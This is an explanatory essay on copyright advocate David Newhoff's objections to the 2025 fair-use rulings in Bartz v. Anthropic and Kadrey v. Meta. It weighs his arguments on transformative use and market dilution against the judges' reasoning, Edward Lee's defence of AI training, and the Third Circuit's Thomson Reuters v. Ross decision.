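# David Newhoff on the Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta Fair-Use Rulings

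## David Newhoff, fair use and the two rulings of June 2025

David Newhoff is an American writer and copyright advocate who has published the blog The Illusion of More since 2012. In June 2025, two federal judges in the Northern District of California ruled, two days apart, that technology companies had made fair use of copyrighted books when they trained large language models on them without permission. (A large language model is a program that produces text using statistical patterns in a very large body of writing.) William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Newhoff disputes the reasoning in both cases and published his first objections within days.

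### Newhoff's background

"I am not an attorney," Newhoff said in an interview for Warfare of Art & Law Podcast's *Copyright Advocate & Author David Newhoff on State Sovereign Immunity, IP, AI*. He studied film at college and then worked for more than twenty years as an editor, director, writer and producer, mostly in New York. He came to copyright around 2011, during the fight over SOPA and PIPA, two anti-piracy bills then before Congress. He did some work for the Copyright Alliance, which campaigns for copyright owners and was run by a friend of his. He later co-founded RightsClick, a software business that helps artists register their works and respond to infringement. He writes openly as a partisan. The biography on his site, which accompanies posts such as The Illusion of More's *Required Viewing*, describes him as an "author, communications professional, and copyright advocate".

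Newhoff's book *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?* (2020) is about a photograph of Wilde that Napoleon Sarony took in New York in 1882 to publicize Wilde's American lecture tour. It became the subject of a Supreme Court case about whether photographs could be copyrighted. On his Authors Guild profile, Newhoff describes the puzzle as how an image made by a machine could be a work of human creativity. The Court upheld Sarony's copyright in 1884 because he had posed Wilde and controlled the details of the scene, so the picture had a human author.

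Generative AI has brought that puzzle back. Under the human authorship requirement, US copyright protects only what humans have authored. Sag (2023), a law professor, told a Senate hearing that copyright law "does not, and should not, recognize computer systems as authors". The US Copyright Office has refused to register works on this ground. Stephen Thaler stated that a machine had produced his image entirely, so the Office had little to decide. Kris Kashtanova claimed a real creative role in making the AI-generated pictures in a comic book, but the Office refused to register those too.

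Newhoff supports the rule but has doubts about how the Office applies it. He thinks a person who uses AI as a tool can still be the author of the result if they contribute the small amount of originality the law requires of anyone. He would have the Office add a checkbox for AI-generated material to its form and leave it to the courts to separate the human contribution from the AI's.

He made that proposal in comments addressing more than a dozen questions from the Office's public inquiry into AI. Newhoff recounted in The Illusion of More's *The War on Smart Continues with Firings at the Library of Congress* that the Office released its report on AI training in May 2025 as a "pre-publication" draft, one day before President Trump dismissed the Office's director, Shira Perlmutter. The report quotes Newhoff's comments in its passage on market dilution, which means harm to a work's market from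 a flood of machine-made works of the same kind, even if none of them copies it. He noted the quotation with some satisfaction in The Illusion of More's *The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law*.

### Fair use and its four factors

Copyright gives authors control over the copying of their works. Fair use is a defence to a claim of infringement: it permits some copying without a licence, and the copier carries the burden of proving that it applies. Congress listed four factors in Section 107 of the Copyright Act for judges to weigh:

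1. The purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the copying is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel gets stronger protection than computer code.
3. The amount and substantiality of the portion that the copier took.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work, or on its value.

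A newspaper critic who quotes three sentences of a new novel in a review is making fair use of it. The second factor favours the novelist because the novel is a creative work, but the critic is commenting on the book and has taken very little of it, and nobody will read the review as a replacement for the novel. If a harsh review makes sales collapse, that loss does not count, because the fourth factor concerns substitutes for a work and criticism is not a substitute. A shop that photocopied the whole novel and sold the copies would lose on every factor.

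Most disputes fall between the critic and the shop, and the factors have no fixed weights. *Fair Use or Foul Play?* (Simon, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the analysis as "very fact-intensive". A transformative use is not necessarily fair.

Two earlier decisions come up constantly in the argument over AI training. One is the Google Books case (2015), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that Google could scan millions of books without permission so that people could search their text. The court found that search was a transformative purpose and that the service did not substitute for the books. AI developers now rely on this holding, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Copyright Law in the Age of AI*.

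In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that the first factor weighed against fair use. The foundation had licensed to a magazine a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince, which Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and the Court found that the photograph and the licensed portrait served substantially the same purpose. When two works share a purpose and the later use is commercial, the Court reasoned, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. *Missed Anthropic Perspectives & Mixed AI Meta-Phors Cloud Copyright Law* (Flynn and Tagavi, 2025) discusses the two AI rulings in light of that test.

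LLRX's *Fair Use in the Age of AI* notes that Alsup cited *Google Books* in his ruling. Newhoff prefers *Warhol*. He told the Warfare of Art & Law Podcast that defendants had stretched the idea of transformation until almost anything a little different from the original would qualify, and that he was glad to see the Supreme Court rein it in. *Warhol* binds every federal judge, but *Google Books* is a Second Circuit decision and is only persuasive authority in California.

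### Bartz v. Anthropic, 23 June 2025

In August 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Alsup set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), and they fall into two periods.

At first Anthropic took books from pirate collections. Early in 2021 its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 books. In June 2021 he took at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a shadow library (a website offering pirated books), and in July 2022 the company took at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic knew all of these were pirated. Alsup wrote that it could have bought books but preferred to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "legal/practice/business slog".

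The company later grew uneasy about training on pirated books, "for legal reasons", but kept them. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then bought millions of print books, many second-hand, and contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put the scans and pirated files into what Alsup called a central library, which it meant to keep permanently, including books it had no plan to train on.

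For training, engineers made working copies of selected books from this library, removed clutter such as page numbers, and converted the text into tokens, which are short sequences of characters represented as numbers. They then copied the tokenised text repeatedly during training. The authors said the finished model also contained compressed copies of their books, memorised almost word for word.

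Alsup did not have to decide whether that was true. Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a judge can give when the material facts are not in real dispute. On such a motion, the judge reads open questions of fact in the other side's favour, so Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books. Where the evidence about what Anthropic had copied was incomplete, he also held that against the company.

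He then judged the training copies, the scanned print books and the pirated library separately.

Judge Alsup ruled for Anthropic on training, calling the use "exceedingly transformative". He did not object to the copies inside the model, because they stayed there. Software filtered the model's output before it reached the public, and the plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy of their books.

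He also ruled, on narrower grounds, that scanning the purchased print books was fair use. Anthropic had replaced each paper copy with a digital one that took up less space and was easier to search. It destroyed the original and did not give the digital copy to anyone else.

Alsup ruled that keeping pirated copies in Anthropic's central library was not fair use. Anthropic argued that it had needed the copies for training, and that this later fair use excused the downloading. Alsup treated the library as a separate use, for which Anthropic had no entitlement to pirated copies, and found that all four fair-use factors weighed against the company. The ruling left Anthropic exposed to liability for millions of books. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), the case ended in a $1.5 billion settlement, which received final approval from a judge in July 2026 and now faces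 several appeals.

### Kadrey v. Meta, 25 June 2025

In Chhabria's older and narrower case, thirteen authors, among them Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Junot Díaz, sued Meta over the books it used to train its Llama models. Meta had downloaded the books from shadow libraries without licences, as the law firm Goodwin explained in *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models Is Fair Use* (2025). Meta also used them in a later stage of training designed to stop the models from memorising and repeating certain text. Both sides asked for summary judgment on fair use.

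Meta won in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The published ruling opens with a publisher's synopsis that records three factors for Meta and one, the nature of the works, for the authors. Chhabria found Meta's use of the books highly transformative. He reasoned that the downloading was also transformative because it led to that use, and he did not treat it as a separate wrong for this purpose. Alsup had rejected that reasoning two days earlier, though on evidence that Anthropic kept a permanent library for other purposes as well.

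Meta's victory depended heavily on what the plaintiffs had failed to argue. Chhabria thought that market dilution could well decide cases of this kind, but the plaintiffs "never so much as mentioned it in their complaint" and had no real evidence of it. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors’ Revenge* quotes him as writing that in future cases "it seems like the plaintiffs will often win", at least on better-developed records. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summed up the decision in a slide as "usually not fair use", with Meta winning because of "poor lawyering".

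The *Kadrey* ruling also concerns only the works of the authors who sued, because the case was not a class action, as Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) points out. Any other writer remained free to sue Meta over the same conduct. *Bartz*, by contrast, was a proposed class action, which the three authors brought on behalf of many others.

### The rulings side by side

The *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* entry in the U.S. Copyright Office's index of fair use cases groups Alsup's conclusions by factor. The table shows them beside Chhabria's.

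| Factor | *Bartz*: training copies | *Bartz*: scanned print books | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and character | For fair use | For fair use | Against | For fair use |
| 2. Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| 3. Amount taken | For fair use | For fair use | Against | For fair use |
| 4. Effect on the market | For fair use | Neutral | Against | For fair use |
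| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use |

The two columns match on every line about training, but the judges disagreed sharply over the fourth factor. Alsup held that competition from works written with Claude's help was not a harm that copyright law addresses. Chhabria held that this kind of competition was such a harm, but that the plaintiffs before him had not proved it. In his opinion in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he accused Alsup by name of "brushing aside concerns" about what generative AI can do to the market for the books it trains on. The judges agreed that copying whole books was reasonable for training, and neither counted lost licence fees for training as market harm.

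Neither group of plaintiffs proved that a model had produced infringing text, as Lee (2025), a law professor who tracks the AI copyright suits, told a Senate hearing three weeks after the rulings. The Anthropic plaintiffs never alleged that one had, and those suing Meta could not show that Llama would reproduce any meaningful portion of their books. Neither judge therefore decided a case in which a chatbot gives users long passages of a novel.

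The rulings also do not bind other judges, even in the same district, because federal district courts are trial courts. That is why Chhabria could reject part of Alsup's reasoning two days after Alsup published it. Lee counted 44 copyright suits then pending against AI companies. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is one of the few others to have produced a fair use decision. A Delaware district court ruled against the AI developer in that case, and Contreras lists the appeal as argued in June 2026. Neither California ruling on training was under appeal when he compiled his list at the end of July 2026. *Bartz* had settled, and in *Kadrey* no one had taken an early appeal on fair use, and a trial was due on other issues.

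Newhoff responded to the rulings in these posts, with the dates on which they first appeared on The Illusion of More:

- 26 June 2025: "Not So Fast: Some Oddities in the Anthropic Fair Use Opinion"
- 7 July 2025: "The Courts Should Embrace the Novelty of Generative AI in Copyright Law"

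## Whether training on books is a transformative use

Alsup and Chhabria agreed that training a language model on books is highly transformative, but they gave different reasons, which conflict on one point.

### How each judge reached "transformative"

Alsup compared training a model to human reading. People read books, remember parts of them and later write their own, and he thought it unthinkable to make them pay each time they recalled something they had read. The plaintiffs had themselves likened training to teaching a person to read and write, but Alsup used the comparison against them, because copyright gives an author no power to stop people learning from a book. National Law Review quotes his comparison of Claude to a "reader aspiring to be a writer", who studies earlier works "to turn a hard corner and create something different". He added that the models had not given the public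 any book's creative elements, or even one author's recognisable style.

The comparison has an obvious weakness because copyright law regulates copying. A person can read a book without copying it, but Anthropic copied each book several times to train on it. In *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, the Copyright Alliance faults Alsup for assuming that people always read to produce new text, when most readers never write a book. It also accuses him of ignoring that the training was commercial.

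Chhabria concluded that Meta had copied the books for a further purpose and that its use had a different character. People read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education, while Llama is a tool that users can ask to edit an email, translate a passage or write a skit. He also rejected the comparison with a human reader, because a model learns statistical patterns by predicting a missing word, checking the prediction and adjusting itself, billions or trillions of times. He thought this difference from reading helped Meta, although Alsup found training transformative because it resembles reading.

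### Newhoff's argument in three premises

Newhoff followed "Not So Fast", his post on the Anthropic ruling, with a second post on The Illusion of More on 7 July, where he set out the objections below. They take up only a few sentences of a post that is mostly about market harm, and he did not number them. As premises they run:

1. The holdings are tautological. Both judges were impressed by a remarkable technology and treated it as a different legal purpose, without properly analysing what the purpose was.
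2. Under *Warhol*, a court has to ask whether the two purposes are really distinct.
3. Chhabria expected machine-written text to compete with books. Books inform and entertain, and so does the text that competes with them, so he could not also find that the purposes differ.

Newhoff concludes that the findings of transformative use are "ripe for significant challenge".

Newhoff's first premise fits Alsup better than Chhabria. Alsup called the technology "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes", which sounds like a remark about its effect on society. The word has a narrower meaning in copyright law, as Newhoff had explained a year earlier when discussing music generators in The Illusion of More's *Music Making Gen AI*. He wrote that transformativeness "is not about technological novelty", or about promises to make the world better, but about whether the use has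 a distinct purpose from the works it draws on. Chhabria did compare the purpose of the books with the purpose of the model. Newhoff may think he identified the wrong purposes, but that doesn't mean Chhabria failed to do the analysis.

*Warhol* supports the second premise, though Newhoff's July post does not explain how the rulings depart from it. Flynn and Tagavi read the decision as a restraint on commercial users in particular, because it focuses on whether the new use substitutes for the original or reaches a different audience. In an earlier post, Newhoff goes further, saying that after *Warhol*, a work that borrows expression must comment in some way on what it borrows. This slightly overstates the rule, because the Supreme Court left room for other justifications.

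The Court's method in *Warhol* matters more here than its exact wording. The Court considered the purpose of only one use of Warhol's portrait, its licence to a magazine to illustrate an article about Prince, rather than the portrait's purpose in general. When a company trains a model, a court must therefore decide which use to assess.

### Is the purpose of training the purpose of the outputs?

On a narrow description, the use is the copying done during training. Its immediate purpose is to adjust the numbers inside the model so that it predicts text better. Nobody reads those copies for pleasure or instruction. If this description is right, Newhoff's third premise fails, because it concerns the purpose of the outputs, which the model produces after training.

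The purpose of training can also be described more broadly, to include the product. Meta and Anthropic trained models to make something people would use, not for the sake of better predictions. Newhoff's argument depends on this broader description, which he assumes in the July post. He is more explicit in his post on music generators, where he endorses the record labels' complaint against Udio, whose program makes songs from short prompts. The labels said that Udio had no functional reason to ingest their recordings "other than to spit out new, competing music files". The Copyright Alliance takes the same view of Claude. It argues that the copying is not transformative if its ultimate purpose is the same as that of the books, even if the model never produces an infringing page.

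A good reason to prefer the wider description is that almost any copier can point to some technical step that ordinary use of a book doesn't involve. A court that looked only at that step would excuse nearly everyone.

But the wider description does not fully support Newhoff's conclusion. Llama also edits emails and translates documents. If some of its output competes with novels, then one of its purposes overlaps with theirs. Chhabria could accept this and still consistently hold that the tool as a whole has a different purpose from a book.

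The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind both judges, accepted a similar combination in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix copied the internal software of Sony's PlayStation to study it and built a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. Although the program competed with the console, the court found it "modestly transformative" and the copying fair. The case shows that a product can compete with the original without having the same purpose in law. It is only a partial answer to Newhoff, because console software is largely functional and gets weaker protection than a novel, and the finished program contained none of Sony's code.

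The phrase "entertain and inform" is also too broad. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court considered a rap group's parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman". Both songs were entertaining commercial records, yet the Court treated the parody as transformative. If a shared purpose of entertainment were enough to lose on the first factor, *Campbell* would have been decided differently. The shared purpose in *Warhol* was far more specific.

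Part of Newhoff's point holds if the use is described more specifically. Suppose someone asks a model for a romance novel and sells the result to romance readers. That book has the same purpose as the romance novels in the training data, however narrowly a court defines that purpose. In its draft report of May 2025, the Copyright Office similarly thought that training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, but that training on one kind of work to make more of that kind for the same audience would be modestly transformative at best.

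So the third premise is stronger against Udio, which makes only music, than against Llama. But Newhoff thought Udio could defend itself by arguing that its new songs no more replace the recordings it copied than a Beyoncé song replaces one by Taylor Swift.

Chhabria seems to have noticed the tension. He wrote that, however transformative training might be, he found it hard to imagine that a company could fairly use books to build a product capable of generating an endless stream of competitors to them. He considered that competition under the fourth factor, as market dilution, and did not change his first-factor finding. The law allows this. But Newhoff can fairly say that difference of purpose is a matter of degree under *Warhol*, and that a judge who expects so much competition should have hesitated before calling the use "highly" transformative. This is a narrower and better objection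 than accusing Chhabria of inconsistency. It does not apply to Alsup, who held that such competition does not count at all.

### Why Newhoff thinks Google Books does not help

Before either California ruling, Newhoff responded to the AI companies' reliance on *Google Books* in *The Generative AI Fair Use Defense Under Google Books*, published on The Illusion of More. He accepts that generative AI is novel, "even revolutionary", but argues that its resemblance to Google Books may end there, because Google's copying produced information about the books. A person could search the collection to learn which books discussed a subject, and might then write another book. In AI training, as Newhoff describes it, the information goes only to the machine. An image generator is trained to make pictures that look like Renaissance paintings, but it does not teach its user about Renaissance painting or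 point to the paintings themselves.

Newhoff admitted in a footnote that this was an oversimplification, and for a chatbot it plainly is, since people ask Claude about Renaissance painting and it answers. But Google's service led searchers back to a particular book, while a chatbot can answer a question without leading anyone to the books it drew on.

Newhoff also objects that the courts are being asked to rule too early. Google's search tool was finished and had a clear purpose when the Second Circuit ruled on it. Generative AI was still developing quickly, and he thought the pending cases would probably end before anyone knew whether a given product would help human authors, which he regards as favourable to fair use, or replace them, which he regards as "fatal" to it. In a companion post he makes much the same point using *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that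 people could record television programmes at home to watch later. He imagines Sony bringing a box of electronic parts to court, unsure what the box would do, and asking for a favourable ruling anyway.

This is a serious point about evidence. The defendant has to prove fair use, so real uncertainty about what a product is for should count against the company that made it and make a judge hesitate to rule without a trial. But the point is in tension with Newhoff's third premise, because a court that cannot yet know what a model is for cannot know that it is for informing and entertaining people. Chhabria was also ruling on models that the public was already using, and he could list things they did.

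### Edward Lee's defence of the findings

Lee told the Senate in July 2025 that he agreed with the finding of fair use in both cases. His argument starts with the history of AI research, in which researchers struggled for many years to make models work well until they discovered the value of scaling, which means training on larger and more diverse collections of data. In his law review article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, he traces the practice to universities and asks courts to consider whether a university that trains a model this way has a fair use purpose.

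Lee believes that a university training AI copies the works for a further purpose, "to research, develop, create, and improve new AI". He thinks the history also explains why companies train models. On this account, a company and a university laboratory can share a purpose, and the company's wish for profit is a separate consideration. A novel is useful to either of them as one small part of a vast and varied collection of language, which is not why people buy novels.

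This argument is stronger than Alsup's comparison with an aspiring writer. It identifies a purpose that does not depend on how impressive the result is, since a laboratory whose model failed would have copied the books for the same reason. That largely answers the charge of tautology. The argument could also resolve Chhabria's alleged inconsistency, because developing an AI system is different from entertaining a reader, whatever customers later do with the system. Lee cites *Warhol* itself in support, along with *Sony* and *Google v. Oracle* (2021), in which the Supreme Court approved Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface to build its Android phone software.

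Lee told the senators that training with a transformative purpose might still be unfair if other factors outweigh that purpose. He gave the example of a model that routinely reproduces protected works because its developer failed to install adequate guardrails. Lee therefore considers a model's outputs, but he can do so without redefining the purpose of the training.

The difficulty with his position is that "new AI" names a kind of technology without specifying what the technology will do. A company could copy a rival's work to develop an AI product that replaces the rival and still satisfy Lee's description of the purpose.

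### Must a transformative use refer back to the original?

The copyright blog Copyhype also criticizes Alsup and reaches Newhoff's conclusion by a different argument. Its *Not That Kind of Transformation* (2025) grants that generative AI may prove transformative in the ordinary sense. But in the legal sense, a use must relate back to the original work, and yielding something new or technically sophisticated is not enough. A parody does this by mocking a song, and a review by assessing a book. Google's search tool did it by providing information about what was in the books. A model that has learned sentence patterns from a thousand novels and then drafts a letter to a landlord has no such connection with any of the novels.

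Newhoff comes close to this when he says that Google Books gave people information about the originals. His July 2025 argument instead depends on whether the outputs serve the same purpose as the books. Copyhype's test has an advantage over that argument because it does not require proof that the outputs compete with anything. A court could apply the test as easily to the letter as to a romance novel, and would not have to decide what a general-purpose model is mainly for.

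*Google v. Oracle* is the main obstacle to this test. Android did not comment on Java or help anyone find out about it. Google used the Java code because programmers already knew it, and the Supreme Court found the use transformative because it helped create a new platform. Copyhype's side can reply that the case concerned functional computer code, and that *Warhol*, decided two years later, put more weight on the reason for borrowing from a particular work. Those replies make the test arguable for novels, but a lower court would have trouble treating it as a settled requirement for all copying.

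### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The court in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* considered several of these arguments about an AI product with only one purpose. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross to build a legal search engine. A lawyer would type a question in ordinary language, and the program would return passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright. The program wrote nothing new, so it was not generative AI.

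Ross needed examples of good and bad answers to train its AI. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that a contractor called LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos for the company. Each memo posed a legal question and gave four to six passages from court opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. The passages labeled "great" were most often the ones that Westlaw had already linked to the headnote behind the question.

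In 2023, Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, largely refused to decide the case against Ross without a trial, but he later changed his mind. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes his ruling of 11 February 2025 as the first US decision on fair use and AI training data. Bibas held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He wrote that the use was not transformative because Ross took them "to make it easier to develop a competing legal research tool".

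The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring states, affirmed that ruling on 29 September 2026. It was the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the panel that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised against Westlaw by name and hoped to replace it, and some law firms did switch. The parties appealed before the lawsuit had ended, and only on fair use and the originality of Westlaw's material, so the decision does not by itself close the case.

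In deciding whether the use was transformative, the court considered the product that the training served as well as the training itself. It accepted that training was an "intermediate step" and that this "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial...* (2026). But Ross had trained the program to benefit its research platform, which did what Westlaw does, so the court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

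That reasoning helps Newhoff considerably. His argument needs courts to consider the product and not just the training, and a federal appeals court has now done so. The reasoning also weakens Lee's broadest formulation, since Ross was developing new AI. The court did not require the product's outputs to resemble the works Ross had copied. Lawyers who used the product saw passages from court opinions, not headnotes.

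Yet the facts were much easier than those in the California cases. Ross's program had a single purpose, the same as Westlaw's, so the court could easily identify it. Llama has many uses, from writing a thriller to correcting a spreadsheet formula, and the ruling does not explain how a judge should describe the purpose of such a product. A Third Circuit decision also does not bind judges in California.

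Lawyers already disagree about how far the Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS will reach. Madigan (2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's view in the title *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, by contrast, calls the decision a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). It argues that the court also misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the panel stressed it was not deciding a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in the pending AI suits almost immediately.

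## Market dilution and harm to human authorship

A company that trains a model for a transformative purpose can still lose on the fourth fair-use factor, on which Alsup and Chhabria disagreed. Newhoff sides with Chhabria but thinks the real harm is larger than the one Chhabria described.

### Chhabria's theory of indirect substitution

Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered three ways in which training a model on a book might harm the market for it. First, the model might reproduce the text, so that people read it there instead of buying the book. Second, the company might deprive the author of a fee for a training licence. Third, in what is called market dilution, people might use the model to produce so many similar books that the author's own sells badly or goes unnoticed, even though none of the new books copies it.

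The claim about reproduced text failed on the facts because neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Chhabria rejected the claim about licence fees as a matter of law. He thought the market dilution argument was "far more promising".

The main legal obstacle was *Campbell*, in which the Supreme Court said that the only harm relevant to the fourth factor is market substitution. Chhabria answered that indirect substitution is still substitution, as when someone buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person. A harsh review can also reduce sales, but it doesn't substitute for the book it criticizes.

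Meta relied on *Connectix*, the PlayStation case, to argue that competition from non-infringing products is legitimate. Chhabria replied that the copiers in such cases had gained nothing from the creative expression in what they copied, whereas training on well-written books makes a model write better. He admitted that dilution had never decided a case before. Courts had usually compared one original with one later work, which could take only a few sales, or had dealt with tools such as Google Books that produced no new books, while a language model can produce millions.

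He expected the damage to vary with what readers want from a work. People choose a news article for its accuracy and a gardening guide for its advice, and may not care who wrote it, so he thought both markets could be badly hurt. Sales of typical romance and spy novels could also fall. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose some of theirs. He was unsure about memoirs, since people read them because of who wrote them. He wrote that generated books would hardly affect sales of Agatha Christie's novels, but might stop the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to keep writing.

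### A romance novel among thousands

Suppose a little-known writer publishes a romance novel, and a company copies it, along with thousands of others, to train a model. People use the model to generate 5,000 romances and sell them cheaply online. None of them contains a sentence or plot from hers. She sells 600 copies this year instead of the 1,000 she would have sold without the generated romances.

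Under Chhabria's ruling, her loss of 400 sales must be compared with what she would have lost if developers had trained their language models without copyrighted books. Suppose that models trained only on Jane Austen and other books out of copyright would have written duller romances and reduced her sales by 100. The copying then caused the other 300 lost sales. If those models would have written equally good romances, the copying caused none of the loss, and she has no dilution claim even though she still lost 400 sales.

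Chhabria thought the difference between the two kinds of model would usually be large, because Meta's own case depended on the value of books as training data. But the plaintiffs gave him no evidence of how large the difference was.

Another difficulty is that the fourth factor concerns only the market for a copied work. If the writer publishes her next novel after the training has finished, the company has not copied it. So the next Agatha Christie may have no claim, even if AI-generated books harm her most.

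### Why the thirteen authors lost

The authors suing Meta had not pleaded dilution, and they offered little beyond an expert's brief discussion of articles about AI-generated books "flooding Amazon". Chhabria wanted to know whether Llama itself could write such books, whether they competed with Sarah Silverman's memoir or the other plaintiffs' works, and how they affected sales. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books, at least shortly afterwards.

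Meta carried the burden of proving fair use, but once a defendant produces evidence that there is no harm, the plaintiff has to answer it with evidence. The plaintiffs instead asked Chhabria to infer harm, as the Second Circuit had done in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a case about a website that let people download whole books free. He refused. The *Hachette* court had only to infer that some readers would take a free copy of the same book, whereas Chhabria would have had to infer that people could and would write competing books with Llama, that readers would buy those books instead of the plaintiffs', and that copyrighted training data had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. He conceded that the result might be "in significant tension with reality".

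The sales evidence was thin on both sides. Llama 3 came out in April 2024, and sales figures for the following months cannot show the effect of later, better models. Reports of a flood of books on Amazon show how many people were uploading but not how many sold.

### The comparison with schoolchildren

Alsup had already rejected the same complaint. He wrote that the authors might as well object to "training schoolchildren to write well", since that too could cause an explosion of competing works. He also wrote that copyright exists "to advance original works of authorship, not to protect authors against competition". Slater and Sinnreich (2025) quote that line with approval in *What History Can Teach Us About Copyright, AI, and ‘Market Floods’*.

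Chhabria called the analogy inapt because a child who has learned to write must still put time and creativity into each story, while one person with a language model can produce countless works with very little of either.

This is a good answer on the amount of harm, but Alsup objected to the kind of harm. He had already imagined an explosion of works, and he still thought copyright didn't protect authors from lawful rivals, however numerous. The better reply, as with his comparison to human readers, is that Anthropic copied the books, which a child learning to write does not do.

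### Newhoff's argument from the purpose of copyright

Newhoff opens his 7 July post on The Illusion of More with a passage from Chhabria on dilution and calls the judge's instincts "well-founded". He also admits that the AI industry's objection to the theory "has some merit" on a traditional reading, because the fourth fair-use factor usually concerns the particular works in a lawsuit. He wants courts to consider more broadly whether generative AI harms authorship itself, which he thinks it can do even where it harms no specific work.

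Newhoff's argument, which he dates to February 2023, starts from the rule that fair use should further the purpose of copyright. That purpose is to promote authorship, which the law treats as human. He concludes that copying books to build a product is not fair use if the product replaces human authors, which works against that purpose, or has nothing to do with them, which does not advance it. The Copyright Office's 2025 report quoted his statement to the Office that a threat to authorship "cannot, by definition, 'promote the progress' of 'authorship'".

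The second kind of product includes much that people enjoy. Newhoff mentions popular online videos that combine a human script with generated pictures and sound, and he grants that they may have creative value. But copyright will not generally protect the generated parts, and many of the makers want a share of advertising revenue, so he places their videos outside the copyright system altogether. He compares generative AI's contribution to copyright with that of the sea, which can wear a stone into a pleasing shape.

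Newhoff makes an exception for products that are demonstrably tools for creators. A novelist might use a chatbot to explore ideas and then write the book herself, which would further copyright's purpose. But someone else could use it to fill Amazon with what he calls "slop", and he again doubts that courts can learn which use prevails. A federal judge in California has run into a similar problem in music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics. At a hearing in October 2026, she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

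That doubt also weakens his argument here. If a court cannot tell whether a product mostly helps authors or mostly replaces them, and the company loses because it bears the burden of proof, nobody has shown that the product threatens authorship.

### Must a fair use serve human authorship?

Courts do consider the purpose of copyright when they decide fair use, so Newhoff's starting point is sound. Chhabria, following *Google v. Oracle*, asked whether Meta's copying would help people create new expression. He concluded that it probably would, which slightly favoured Meta, but he treated this as one consideration among several. Newhoff treats it as a threshold that a defendant must cross before the four factors matter. However, he predicted in his 2024 post on music generators, on The Illusion of More, that courts would not rule on that threshold question at summary judgment, and neither judge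 did.

His account of copyright's purpose is easier to dispute. Chhabria quoted an older Supreme Court statement that copyright aims at the "broad public availability of literature, music, and the other arts". On that view, copyright rewards authors in order to give the public access to their work, and AI output that nobody owns can also serve the public quite well. For example, an AI-generated guide to pruning roses may help a gardener, who is free to copy it for the neighbours.

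*Sony v. Universal* weighs against the claim that a product irrelevant to authorship cannot be fair use. People who taped television programmes wrote nothing and helped nobody else to write, yet their copying was fair use. Newhoff could answer that the video recorder brought human works to more viewers. That is true, but it means that audience access counts towards fair use as well as the production of new works.

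Mateusz Blaszczyk, a legal scholar, argues that the incentive principle is a rhetorical fiction and that copyright mainly benefits corporations. Newhoff replies in The Illusion of More's *A Response to Post Humanist Copyright Paper by Matt Blaszczyk* that independent creators lose out more because they don't understand the law and fail to register their works. He may well be right, but his observation comes from his own work with these creators and doesn't measure how far copyright motivates anyone to write.

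The claim about replacement is much stronger than the one about irrelevance. If generated books drive people out of writing, the public eventually loses books that only those people would have written. But this repeats Chhabria's reasoning about incentives and needs the same evidence.

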